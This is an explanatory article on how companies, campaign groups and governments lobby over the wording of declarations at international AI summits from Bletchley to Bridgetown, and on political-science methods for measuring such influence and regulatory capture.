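# Lobbying before international AI summits and its influence on their declarations

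## The summits, their declarations and how the texts are written

At the international AI summits, governments discuss artificial intelligence with the companies that build it, researchers and campaign groups. The first took place in 2023. Most have ended in a declaration, a political text that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. Companies, their trade associations, campaign groups and philanthropic funders have no say over the text but try to shape it beforehand. Governments also press one another.

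### The meetings so far

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand added its name almost a year later, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

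South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, which has an annexed statement on AI safety science. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only 20 governments as participants, fewer than signed the Ministerial Statement. China is on that list but signed none of the texts.

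The third summit, the AI Action Summit, was much larger than the earlier ones. France hosted it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries on the day; CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

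India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, reported delegates from over 100 countries, including more than 20 heads of state. The summit produced the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) listed 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, this time including both the United States and China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* later put the total at 91.

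The United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It was not part of the numbered series, which Switzerland will host next. More than 250 representatives attended, according to 谭's Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The organisers had planned only calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a call offers less evidence of bargaining than a negotiated declaration, because governments did not set out to negotiate its wording.

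### What "non-binding" means, and why the words still matter

Summit declarations are not legally binding, so no parliament has to ratify them and no court can enforce them. Their wording reflects this. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) contrasted the summits with two binding instruments, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. She called the summits pageantry and worried that symbolic gestures would hide the need for enforceable rules.

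Governments handle these texts with some care, so there is reason to lobby over the wording. When the EU's member states approved the Paris statement, Italy recorded a reservation about one item, a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Italy said that too few details were available and that it would decide later whether to join, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). The reservation makes sense only if Italian officials thought that someone might later cite the endorsement to press Italy for something, perhaps money or staff.

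Precedent also shapes the scope and wording of the declarations. A footnote in the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, citing "the approach of previous Summits". The Bridgetown organisers also left out military uses. IAPS found that the New Delhi Declaration consists largely of aspirational language from past UN resolutions. Once governments have accepted a phrase, later drafters can easily reuse it, and a government that objects has to explain what has changed.

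Voluntary commitments can also become binding rules. At Bletchley, according to the chair's summary, several participants suggested that existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. French President Emmanuel Macron went further in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate and more recent text, before they gain access to markets, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. That remains a proposal, but a company that expects such proposals to succeed has good reason to care about a voluntary text before it becomes binding.

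Reputation also affects hosts and signatories. CSIS observed that the two refusals to sign dominated the news from Paris. France had used the summit to attract investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. That gave it a motive to prefer an optimistic text, though the motive alone does not show that investors changed the wording.

Company commitments are voluntary pledges that companies, not states, sign at a summit. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 16 companies signed at first, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025. The states' Seoul Declaration merely "notes" these commitments. News reports often conflate declarations with company commitments,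 but a company has a different role in each. It can only lobby over a declaration, since governments decide what goes in, but it has a veto over its own pledge because it can decline to sign. The distinction is less clear for Macron's Paris Call, which both 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed.

### From agenda to signature

The host first sets the agenda, deciding which subjects a summit takes up before anyone discusses wording. For Bletchley, the UK government published five objectives on 4 September 2023, two months ahead. They centred the meeting on risks that the most powerful AI systems create or make significantly worse. In the same announcement, the government introduced the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, who were beginning discussions with countries and "some frontier AI organisations". It also said there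 that the objectives built on an earlier round of consultation, but the only participants it identified were civil society groups at a roundtable the week before.

The UK government had already set the five objectives for the Bletchley summit when it began consulting more widely. Its summary of this engagement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reports 24 events. Partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the trade association of British technology companies. Business leaders and venture capital firms had separate roundtables. Participants raised deepfakes, bias and lost jobs, and some warned that complicated rules would favour the technology giants over small firms. The summary attributes no view to a named participant, so nobody can trace an argument from a particular roundtable to the declaration. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*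 describes the Academy's own event as a private roundtable, one of four official ones whose outcomes "aim to feed directly into the Summit planning".

Later hosts consulted in other ways. Before Paris, a working group on AI governance met for seven months, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. Three months before New Delhi, Geneva hosted a one-hour lunchtime event, whose concept note is *Advancing Innovation for Equitable AI Access* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The seven-month group gave participants much more opportunity to be heard than the hour in Geneva did, even if organisers describe both as consultation.

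Officials then write a draft declaration based on the agenda and send it to the participating governments. Diplomats and experts usually work on a conference's final document for weeks, as Worldcrunch explained after the Paris summit. They put brackets around passages they cannot agree on, and only a few brackets should remain by the time the leaders arrive.

The fullest public record of this stage concerns the Paris summit and comes from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet. On 2 December 2024 the Council authorised the European Commission to negotiate on the Union's behalf. The Commission showed drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, it submitted a final version, which the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial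 intelligence* (2025) describes as "revised to reflect the feedback received from the delegations".

After that, member states could only accept or refuse. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked them on 5 February to answer YES or NO by noon the next day. The deadline was extended by some hours, and by the evening all had voted in favour. The version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, still has "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. These papers cover only the EU's side. They do not show which words the EU's comments changed, or what the US or China sent to the French organisers.

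For New Delhi, the publicly visible part of the timeline was shorter. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft, went to national officials on 10 February 2026, about ten days before the summit closed. It was marked as "intended for a specific community of recipients", and outsiders read the text because journalists obtained it. Table.Media, a German news outlet, published a Council copy, and MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) reported on a draft the news service had obtained.

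Last, the host gathers endorsements. This can continue long after the summit ends, so published totals differ and any count needs a date.

### Where outsiders can act

Lobbying is any attempt by an outside party to shape a text that it does not decide. Companies lobby, and so do campaign groups that want stricter language. CSIS reported that in February 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns of extreme risks from AI, called on countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the text vague and unambitious.

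Government pressure is an attempt by one government to change a text that another government is drafting. It can be routine, such as the written comments that EU member states made on the Paris draft, or more forceful, such as a threat not to sign. The distinction from lobbying matters because only a government can offer or withhold its signature, which companies and campaign groups cannot do. A company may ask its home government to use its signature in this way, and a single change of wording can then result from both lobbying and government pressure.

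Access is the chance to put one's case to those who draft the text. On 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, techUK (2024) hosted a meeting between more than 50 senior business representatives and Michelle Donelan, the technology minister of Britain, which co-hosted the summit. The meeting gave them access, but their influence is the difference between the text that governments adopted and the text they would have adopted without the lobbying, which nobody can observe. The date gives some reason to doubt that they had influence, because the wording was nearly final by 14 May if Seoul followed a similar calendar to Paris.

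Philanthropic funders have access too. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and techUK as guests at Bletchley, along with the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of work on AI risk) and the Omidyar Group (which manages the philanthropy and investments of eBay's founder). The same person can have ties to both industry and philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, an AI investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke at a side event in New Delhi alongside ministers and the head of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Being on a guest list or panel does not show whether someone asked for anything, or what they asked for.

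Outsiders have fewer ways to influence a summit as preparations go on. Before the agenda is public, a company or campaigner needs to persuade only a handful of officials to include or exclude a subject. Once a draft is circulating, outsiders need a leaked copy or a friendly government that will present their comments as its own. In the last days, they can do little except urge governments to sign or stay away.

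Influence is harder to trace at the early steps than at the late ones. Late steps leave dated drafts, votes and lists of signatories. Early conversations about the agenda may leave no public minutes, and they happen before there is a text to compare with later versions. If officials drop a subject before they start drafting, the drafts will not show that it was removed.

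## How influence on a negotiated text can be measured

Suppose a company asks a host government to delete a sentence from a draft summit declaration, and the final version omits it. The company had influence only if the sentence would otherwise have stayed in, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the request. Another government might already have objected to the sentence, or an official might have thought the paragraph too long.

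Political scientists have met the same problem in studying legislatures, the European Union and environmental treaty talks, and have developed several methods that partly overcome it. Each method produces fairly predictable errors, so it helps to know which one was used to support a claim that somebody "shaped" a declaration.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, define influence counterfactually, as the extent to which the outcome would have been different without the actor. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, give a more specific definition, under which a non-governmental organisation (NGO) has influence when it intentionally transmits information that alters negotiators' behaviour.

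Definitions of influence differ on whether to include cases where officials soften a text because they expect an industry to complain or invest elsewhere. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, includes them because the industry's preferences caused the change, but Betsill and Corell's condition excludes them because the industry transmitted nothing to the officials. If influence means the difference that an actor's own effort makes, it also excludes officials' unprompted caution, however much that caution affects the wording.

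A little notation makes the problem precise. Place every possible version of a declaration on a scale of length L, for instance from no safety obligations at one end to strict ones at the other. Let x be the position of the adopted text and p the position that the actor would like best, its ideal point. Let c be the position of the text that governments would have adopted without the actor's effort. Then:

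influence = (|c − p| − |x − p|) / L

The vertical bars mean distance, regardless of direction. The result is positive if the actor's effort brought the text closer to what the actor wanted, and zero if the effort changed nothing. Researchers can take x from the declaration and estimate p from what the actor demanded. They cannot observe c, and their methods differ mainly in what they use in its place.

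### Asking the participants

The simplest way to estimate influence is to ask people to judge it, and researchers call the result attributed influence. They can ask lobbyists who were there to rate themselves or one another, or ask outside experts. Dür sees an advantage in this method because respondents can take account of every channel of influence at once, including conversations that left no record.

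Respondents may also have reasons to misstate their influence. An association may exaggerate its influence to please its members, while a company may downplay its own to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, Dür reports, NGOs complained that business had far more influence than they did, and business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. Experts have less at stake, but they may repeat common beliefs, such as the idea that big companies are powerful, or judge an actor's whole record by one famous case.

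Tallberg and colleagues applied this method carefully. They approached a random sample of 900 NGOs, a term that included business associations as well as campaign groups, and obtained 423 completed questionnaires. The organisations dealt with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme or one of three regional organisations. Respondents rated their organisation's impact on policy from 1 to 10. About 45 per cent of those dealing with the UN's central bodies chose a score above 5, compared with about 25 per cent of those dealing with the Environment Programme.

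The researchers then looked for signs of strategic answers. Organisations that depend on membership fees might be expected to exaggerate their influence, but their average rating did not differ significantly from that of the others. For-profit organisations did not rate themselves significantly lower than non-profit ones. In 19 interviews, national and UN officials also gave no sign of seeing a gap between these groups. These checks can detect one group exaggerating more than another, but not every group exaggerating by the same amount.

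Organisations that supplied more information and had more access reported more influence, most clearly at the UN and the Environment Programme. Tallberg and colleagues found no support, or only mixed support, for rival explanations based on money, alliances or public campaigns. However, the same person reported both an organisation's access and its influence, and someone who feels important may rate both highly. Similar caution applies to a single insider's account of an AI summit, because it is also a measure of attributed influence and has only one respondent.

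### Measuring how close the text came to a demand

Preference attainment is a measure of how close the final text lies to what an actor wanted. On the scale above, the usual formula is:

preference attainment = 1 − |x − p| / L

A score of 1 means that the actor got exactly what it wanted, and 0 means that the text is at the far end of the scale. The formula requires only a text and a demand, so researchers can apply it to many cases. They can also use it when talks were secret, because the effect of those talks should appear in the text. The formula's weakness is that it does not include c.

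Another version measures movement. With d for the position of an earlier draft, it is:

movement = (|d − p| − |x − p|) / L

This is the formula for influence with the draft in place of the unobservable text c. It gives the right answer if the draft would have stayed the same without the actor's effort, which is a strong assumption when dozens of governments are commenting on the draft.

An invented example shows how measuring influence can go wrong. On a scale from 0 to 10, a declaration at 0 leaves safety entirely to companies and one at 10 promises binding rules. The host circulates a draft at 4. A company whose ideal point is 2 sends a letter that no official reads. A powerful government then announces that it will not sign anything above 3. Several other governments would willingly accept 1, but a campaign group whose ideal point is 9 persuades one delegation to hold out against them.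 The governments adopt a text at 3.

| Invented actor | Ideal point | Preference attainment | Movement from draft | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Campaign group | 9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The company scores 1 − |3 − 2| / 10 = 0.9, and the text moved toward its position, from 4 to 3. But the company had no influence, because the text would have ended at 3 without its letter. The campaign group scores poorly, and the text moved away from its position. It was still the only outside party with influence, because the text would have ended at 1 without its work. The last column can be filled in only because the case is invented.

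Actors with moderate positions also get high scores more easily. If a text landed at a random point on the 0-to-10 scale, an actor with an ideal point of 5 would score 0.75 on average, while an actor at either end would average 0.5. A company that asks for "balanced" language may therefore look successful whatever it does. Dür suggests that this bias against extreme positions may explain an odd result in Verschuren and Arts's study of the 1992 UN climate convention, in which the United States scored well below the EU and Japan and barely above the oil exporters. The study used paired comparisons, a method that records which actor in every possible pair had the position closer to the outcome. The closer actor gets 1 point and the other gets 0, or each gets half a point if they tie. Analysts then discount successes that had other causes.

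Paired comparisons also take a lot of work. With n actors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 58 signatories reported on the day at Paris would make 1,653 pairs for every disputed point, not counting companies or campaign groups.

A company's public submission may not reveal its ideal point, because the company may have chosen its stated position for tactical reasons. In the invented case, the company could have asked for 0 in the hope of getting 2. A researcher who took the request at face value would have scored the company 0.7 instead of 0.9. A company could also find out what governments were about to agree, ask for that and score 1.

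Averaging a group's success over many points can also be misleading, because the points do not matter equally. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on 20 per cent of issues and fails on the rest. Its average is low, but it has done very well if those issues include everything it cares about. A company might not mind losing on ten sentences about inclusion and sustainability if governments drop the one about licensing.

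Researchers also have to decide what would happen if talks failed, an outcome they call the reversion point. According to *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), assessments of success change depending on whether researchers take the reversion point into account. For a summit declaration, the obvious reversion point is no declaration, though one could argue for the previous summit's text, since officials can fall back on language governments have already accepted. An actor that wanted no declaration has failed by the first standard once governments adopt one, but may have succeeded by the second if the new text is weaker than the last.

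### Comparing drafts

Researchers can compare drafts to see what changed and roughly when, which narrows the possible causes. If a sentence disappears between drafts dated 14 and 21 January, a letter sent on 28 January cannot have removed it. A rare phrase that appears first in a company's submission and then in the next draft is stronger evidence of that submission's influence than a stock phrase such as "trustworthy AI" would be, though both documents may have borrowed it from a third. IAPS found that much of the New Delhi Declaration repeated past UN resolutions, so wording that matches someone's demands may have come from those resolutions instead.

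Comparing drafts requires at least two dated versions, and preferably a complete series with the comments that governments submitted. Without those comments, the comparison does not show who asked for a change. It also cannot show a change that someone made and reversed between two surviving versions.

A more basic problem is that lobbying may already have shaped the earliest available draft. Dür discusses a study by Schneider and Baltz, who examined 15 EU legislative proposals in four countries. They compared each interest group's distance from the responsible ministry's initial position with its distance from the country's final position. On many issues, no outside group contested the ministry. The groups may have agreed with the ministry, but officials may also have taken the groups' demands into account before choosing their initial position. In that case, the measure would show no influence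 even though the groups had a good deal of it.

The drafts of the Paris and New Delhi declarations that outsiders have seen date from the last weeks of preparation, so a study that starts with them can measure only the effect of late comments.

### Tracing the steps

Process tracing means testing a causal claim against the step-by-step record of how a decision was made. Researchers examine what an actor wanted, whom it approached, how officials responded, whether the text changed afterwards, and how satisfied the actor was with the result. They aim to connect the actor's demand to the wording through events that a rival explanation would not predict.

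Dür's prominent example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders. She argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1980s treaty reform behind the EU's single market. Her evidence included its access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing of its activity. Each of these would be fairly likely if the group had influence, but could also occur if governments wanted a single market for their own reasons, so her argument depends on how well one can rule out that possibility.

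Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test for evidence. They differ in how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the company had influence | Chance if it had none | Example before a summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Fairly high | Almost as high | The company's chief executive met the minister |
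| Hoop | Close to certain | Moderate | The company made its request before the wording changed |
| Smoking gun | Low | Close to zero | An official's email tells colleagues to make the change because the company asked |
| Doubly decisive | Close to certain | Close to zero | A complete drafting log names the company as the source of the change |

A claim has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. A smoking gun comes close to proving a claim, while its absence does little damage, because most influential companies would leave no such email behind. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that replaces these sharp categories with degrees of probability. That work uses Bayes' rule, which tells a researcher how far to revise a belief in light of new evidence:

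new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence with influence / chance of the evidence without it)

In another invented example, a researcher starts with a 20 per cent estimate, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company caused a particular deletion. She then learns that its chief executive met the minister. If such a meeting had a 90 per cent chance of happening with influence and 75 per cent without, the ratio is 1.2, and her estimate rises only to about 23 per cent. If she instead finds the official's email, which had a 10 per cent chance of turning up with influence and 0.2 per cent without, the ratio is 50, and her estimate rises to about 93 per cent. If she searches for the email and finds nothing, her estimate falls from 20 to about 18 per cent. Nobody knows such probabilities exactly for a real summit, but writing down rough ones forces a researcher to ask how often ministers meet executives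 whose requests they then ignore.

Pieces of evidence add up only if they are independent. Three newspaper articles that rely on one anonymous official amount to one piece of evidence. Rival explanations can also coincide or include one another, as Sherry Zaks pointed out in work cited in Collier's addendum. For instance, if a company persuaded its home government to object to a sentence, proof of government pressure would not refute a claim about lobbying, because the lobbying would have led to that pressure.

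Process tracing takes so much work that researchers can study only a few cases, often the most controversial ones, which may not be typical. The record usually has gaps, and Dür warns that researchers may mistake missing proof of influence for proof that there was none. Researchers use interviews to fill the gaps, but lobbyists tend to claim impact and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them. People also remember events as tidier than they were.

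Researchers can agree on what a lobby group achieved and still disagree on how influential it was. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that wanted to stop a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The forum succeeded, and it also got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The study's author still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Researchers would avoid some of this disagreement if they stated beforehand what change in the text would count as large.

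Dür recommends combining methods. He expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because some steps in the causal chain go unobserved, and preference attainment to overestimate it, because an outcome can match an actor's preferences for reasons other than its lobbying. One procedure he describes combines an actor's view of its own influence, other participants' views of that influence, and the researcher's own tracing of events. If the results conflict, no formula reconciles them, and the researcher has to explain why one source is wrong.

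### Errors that more data may not remove

Even with a good archive, researchers can misjudge influence, most commonly by overlooking shared preferences. A host that wants investment and a company that wants light rules may favour the same paragraph without either having persuaded the other. Influence is also hard to distinguish from agreement because lobbyists direct much of their effort at policymakers who already agree with them. Beyers and Hanegraaff (2016), in *Balancing Friends and Foes*, interviewed 228 representatives of businesses, NGOs and research organisations at a World Trade Organization ministerial conference and two UN climate conferences. They asked each one how they divided their advocacy between policymakers who agreed with them, opposed them or had not decided. On average, 49 per cent of the effort went to those who already agreed, 28 per cent to the undecided and 23 per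 cent to opponents.

Friendly meetings are therefore weak evidence of persuasion. They may still have an effect, because an ally with better arguments can win over other delegations. Beyers and Hanegraaff give this as one reason for talking to allies. To tell whether a meeting had this effect, a researcher would have to find out what the ally did differently afterwards. Researchers also cannot assume that all outside groups agree with governments to the same degree. According to *Whose side are you on?* (2019), the type of group is a key factor in how far national interest groups support states in global politics, but its effect depends on the institution and the issue.

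Anticipation is harder still to detect. In Dür's example, the European Commission is likely to foresee how farm lobbies will react to any proposed reform of the EU's farm policy. The lobbies may then do very little, because they already like the proposal. Before an AI summit, officials might similarly leave out a sentence on licensing because they expect a large company or a foreign government to reject it. Access records would show no meeting, and a comparison of drafts would show no deletion. The best evidence would be an internal note in which an official explains the omission, but governments seldom publish such notes.

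Opposing lobbies can also cancel each other out. If a company and a campaign group push with equal force for opposite changes to a sentence, the wording may stay the same, and an observer who looks only for changes will conclude that neither had any influence. Yet the campaign group, despite getting nothing it wanted, would have prevented a change it considered worse. Political scientists call such efforts counteractive lobbying.

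Finally, a subject that somebody kept off the agenda has no position on the scale. Dür gives the hypothetical example of an EU law that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had settled its contents before the Commission published its proposal. A researcher might wrongly infer that the groups had no influence. For summits, the best available check is to compare what different groups were asking for before the host announced its agenda with the subjects the host left out. Even a clear pattern would need further evidence, since hosts drop subjects for many reasons, including lack of time.

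Large samples might average out some of these errors. Dür reports on a US project that followed 98 policy issues, which its researchers chose by asking randomly selected lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. Money was a weak predictor of success, and business did only slightly better than other groups. The AI summits have produced far too few declarations for such a study. Splitting each declaration into dozens of passages would not create independent cases, because the same host wrote the passages and the same governments negotiated them together.

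### What researchers found at other conferences

Trade and climate conferences are the closest well-studied comparison to AI summits. They also bring together governments, companies and campaign groups to discuss a text that only the governments can adopt. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike AI summits, the World Trade Organization and the UN climate convention have permanent institutions and binding agreements.

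*Interest groups at transnational negotiation conferences* (2015) examines why groups attend these conferences in large numbers when attendance is expensive and their chances of influencing policy appear slim. It draws on 349 interviews with interest group representatives and 129 with government delegates. *Balancing Inside and Outside Lobbying* (2016), which uses 232 interviews from trade and climate conferences, offers part of an answer. Groups lobby partly to sustain their own organisations, and competition for resources significantly affects how they divide their work between direct contact with policymakers and public campaigns. A campaign group may hold a press conference at a summit to show its donors that it is active, and a trade association may arrange a dinner for the benefit of its members.

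The number of meetings, events or badges is therefore a poor measure of influence on a declaration. A group may send many people because it needs to be seen, and one that already has what it wants may not attend. Attendance lists and lobbying disclosures help show who had access, but they are weak evidence of influence.

Betsill and Corell similarly wanted researchers studying environmental talks to collect evidence of influence more systematically. Greenspan's *April 5 Reaction Paper* (2005), a student summary of their article, explains that they looked at the results of NGOs' activities as well as the activities themselves, which included waiting in corridors, telephoning delegates and searching bins and photocopiers for documents. Their companion article, *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001), applied the same framework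 to the UN convention on desertification and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which kept the standard of proof the same for both.

Other researchers have used preference attainment to study this kind of conference. In *Strategies to Policy Success*, Lucas drew on about 500 interviews covering 15 policy cases in global trade and climate talks. She compared each case's final outcome with each advocate's initial position to find out whether contact with policymakers, cooperation with other groups or public campaigning led to more success. She argued that one cannot judge a strategy without considering its setting, including how extreme the advocate's position was and whether the advocate had allies. Because success here means closeness to the outcome, an advocate can succeed through others' work, as in the invented example.

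### Regulatory capture

Critics of AI companies' role in policy often speak of regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as requiring a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Capture is therefore harder to prove than influence. For example, a company that persuades a government to correct a technical mistake has influenced policy without capturing it.

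Definitions of regulatory capture vary. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep out competitors. Later scholars added the opposite case, where an industry obtains rules that are too weak or avoids rules altogether. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's much looser definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. By that definition, almost all successful lobbying is capture, whether or not the public suffers, and the word means little more than "influence".

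*Law Proofing the Future* cites fast innovation, concentrated resources and the gap between what companies and regulators know as reasons to take the risk seriously in AI. Officials who know they lack expertise look for it, and the companies that can supply it have a stake in what the officials decide. Tallberg and colleagues describe much the same exchange between international organisations and NGOs, in which officials grant access and receive useful but slanted information. They expect NGOs to have some influence on the resulting decisions even when officials know about the slant, because checking everything would take too many resources.

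To find out how AI companies try to influence policy in the United States, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Their interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States with a few in Europe. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of possible channels, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most. These six came up most often:

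| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or favouring research that suits the industry |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
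| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists |

Interviewees described companies setting the agenda by warning of losing a race with China, or by running workshops for policymakers on which risks deserved attention. Some also worried about voluntary commitments, because governments may take the safety practices that companies publish as the starting point for regulation. One policy executive at a European think tank thought the period before officials draft a law was potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like.

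The interviewees' main fear differed from Stigler's. Most were concerned that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI already amounted to capture, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that the policy had been captured.

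The figures in the table are a form of attributed influence, as reported by informed observers. They show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies use it or how often it works. Since the interviewer supplied a list, some answers may reflect the prompt. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded current employees of AI developers, who know the lobbying best but also have reasons to misdescribe it. The interviews also concerned domestic policy in one country, and Wei and colleagues caution that capture in international institutions may look very different. A summit declaration regulates nobody, so a claim that an industry had "captured" one would also have to show that its wording led to some later rule or to the absence of one.

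*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examines news articles from around large global AI events. It identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a good record of what companies do and say in public during a summit, but it is much less likely to include a private conversation about the agenda six months earlier. If companies behave in ways that often lead to capture elsewhere, that is a reason to investigate a particular declaration, but the investigator still has to show which words would have been different without that behaviour.

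## Who had access to the organisers

Access is easier to document than influence. Hosts publish guest lists and working group members, and some governments publish their ministers' meetings with outsiders. Britain left a fairly detailed record for the Bletchley summit. France released mostly totals for Paris, and there is little public record for New Delhi and Bridgetown.

### The guest list at Bletchley

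In early October 2023 Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, announced that only about 100 people would attend. He cited the small venue and the aim of a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The organisers planned to split the places roughly between foreign cabinet ministers, chief executives of leading AI companies, academics and civil society.

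The UK government's final guest list for the AI Safety Summit has 120 entries, not counting the British hosts: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry (a third of the total), 27 governments and 7 multilateral organisations. Officials put the list online only on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, according to the update history of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023).

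These shares depend on how one sorts the guests, and moving a handful of names would change the balance between the industry section and the academic and civil society section. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted only 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, with trade bodies such as techUK among the rest, and found that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries although they belong to the same group. The industry section includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, while the academic and civil society section includes Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company with its own industry place, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is part of the British state.

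No trade union was on the guest list. On 30 October the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, coordinated an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Its signatories included non-profits and unions. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* described the letter as criticism of the guest list. The three groups also objected to the summit's agenda.

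### British ministers' diaries

Companies are much more prominent in Britain's logs of ministerial meetings than on the summit guest list. The logs cover the months before the summit, while the guest list covers only its two days, by which time the text of the declaration is largely settled.

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss safe development and how to govern AI, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). He announced the summit two weeks later. The executives may have encouraged him to hold it, but the timing fits equally well with the government already planning a summit and wanting to hear their views.

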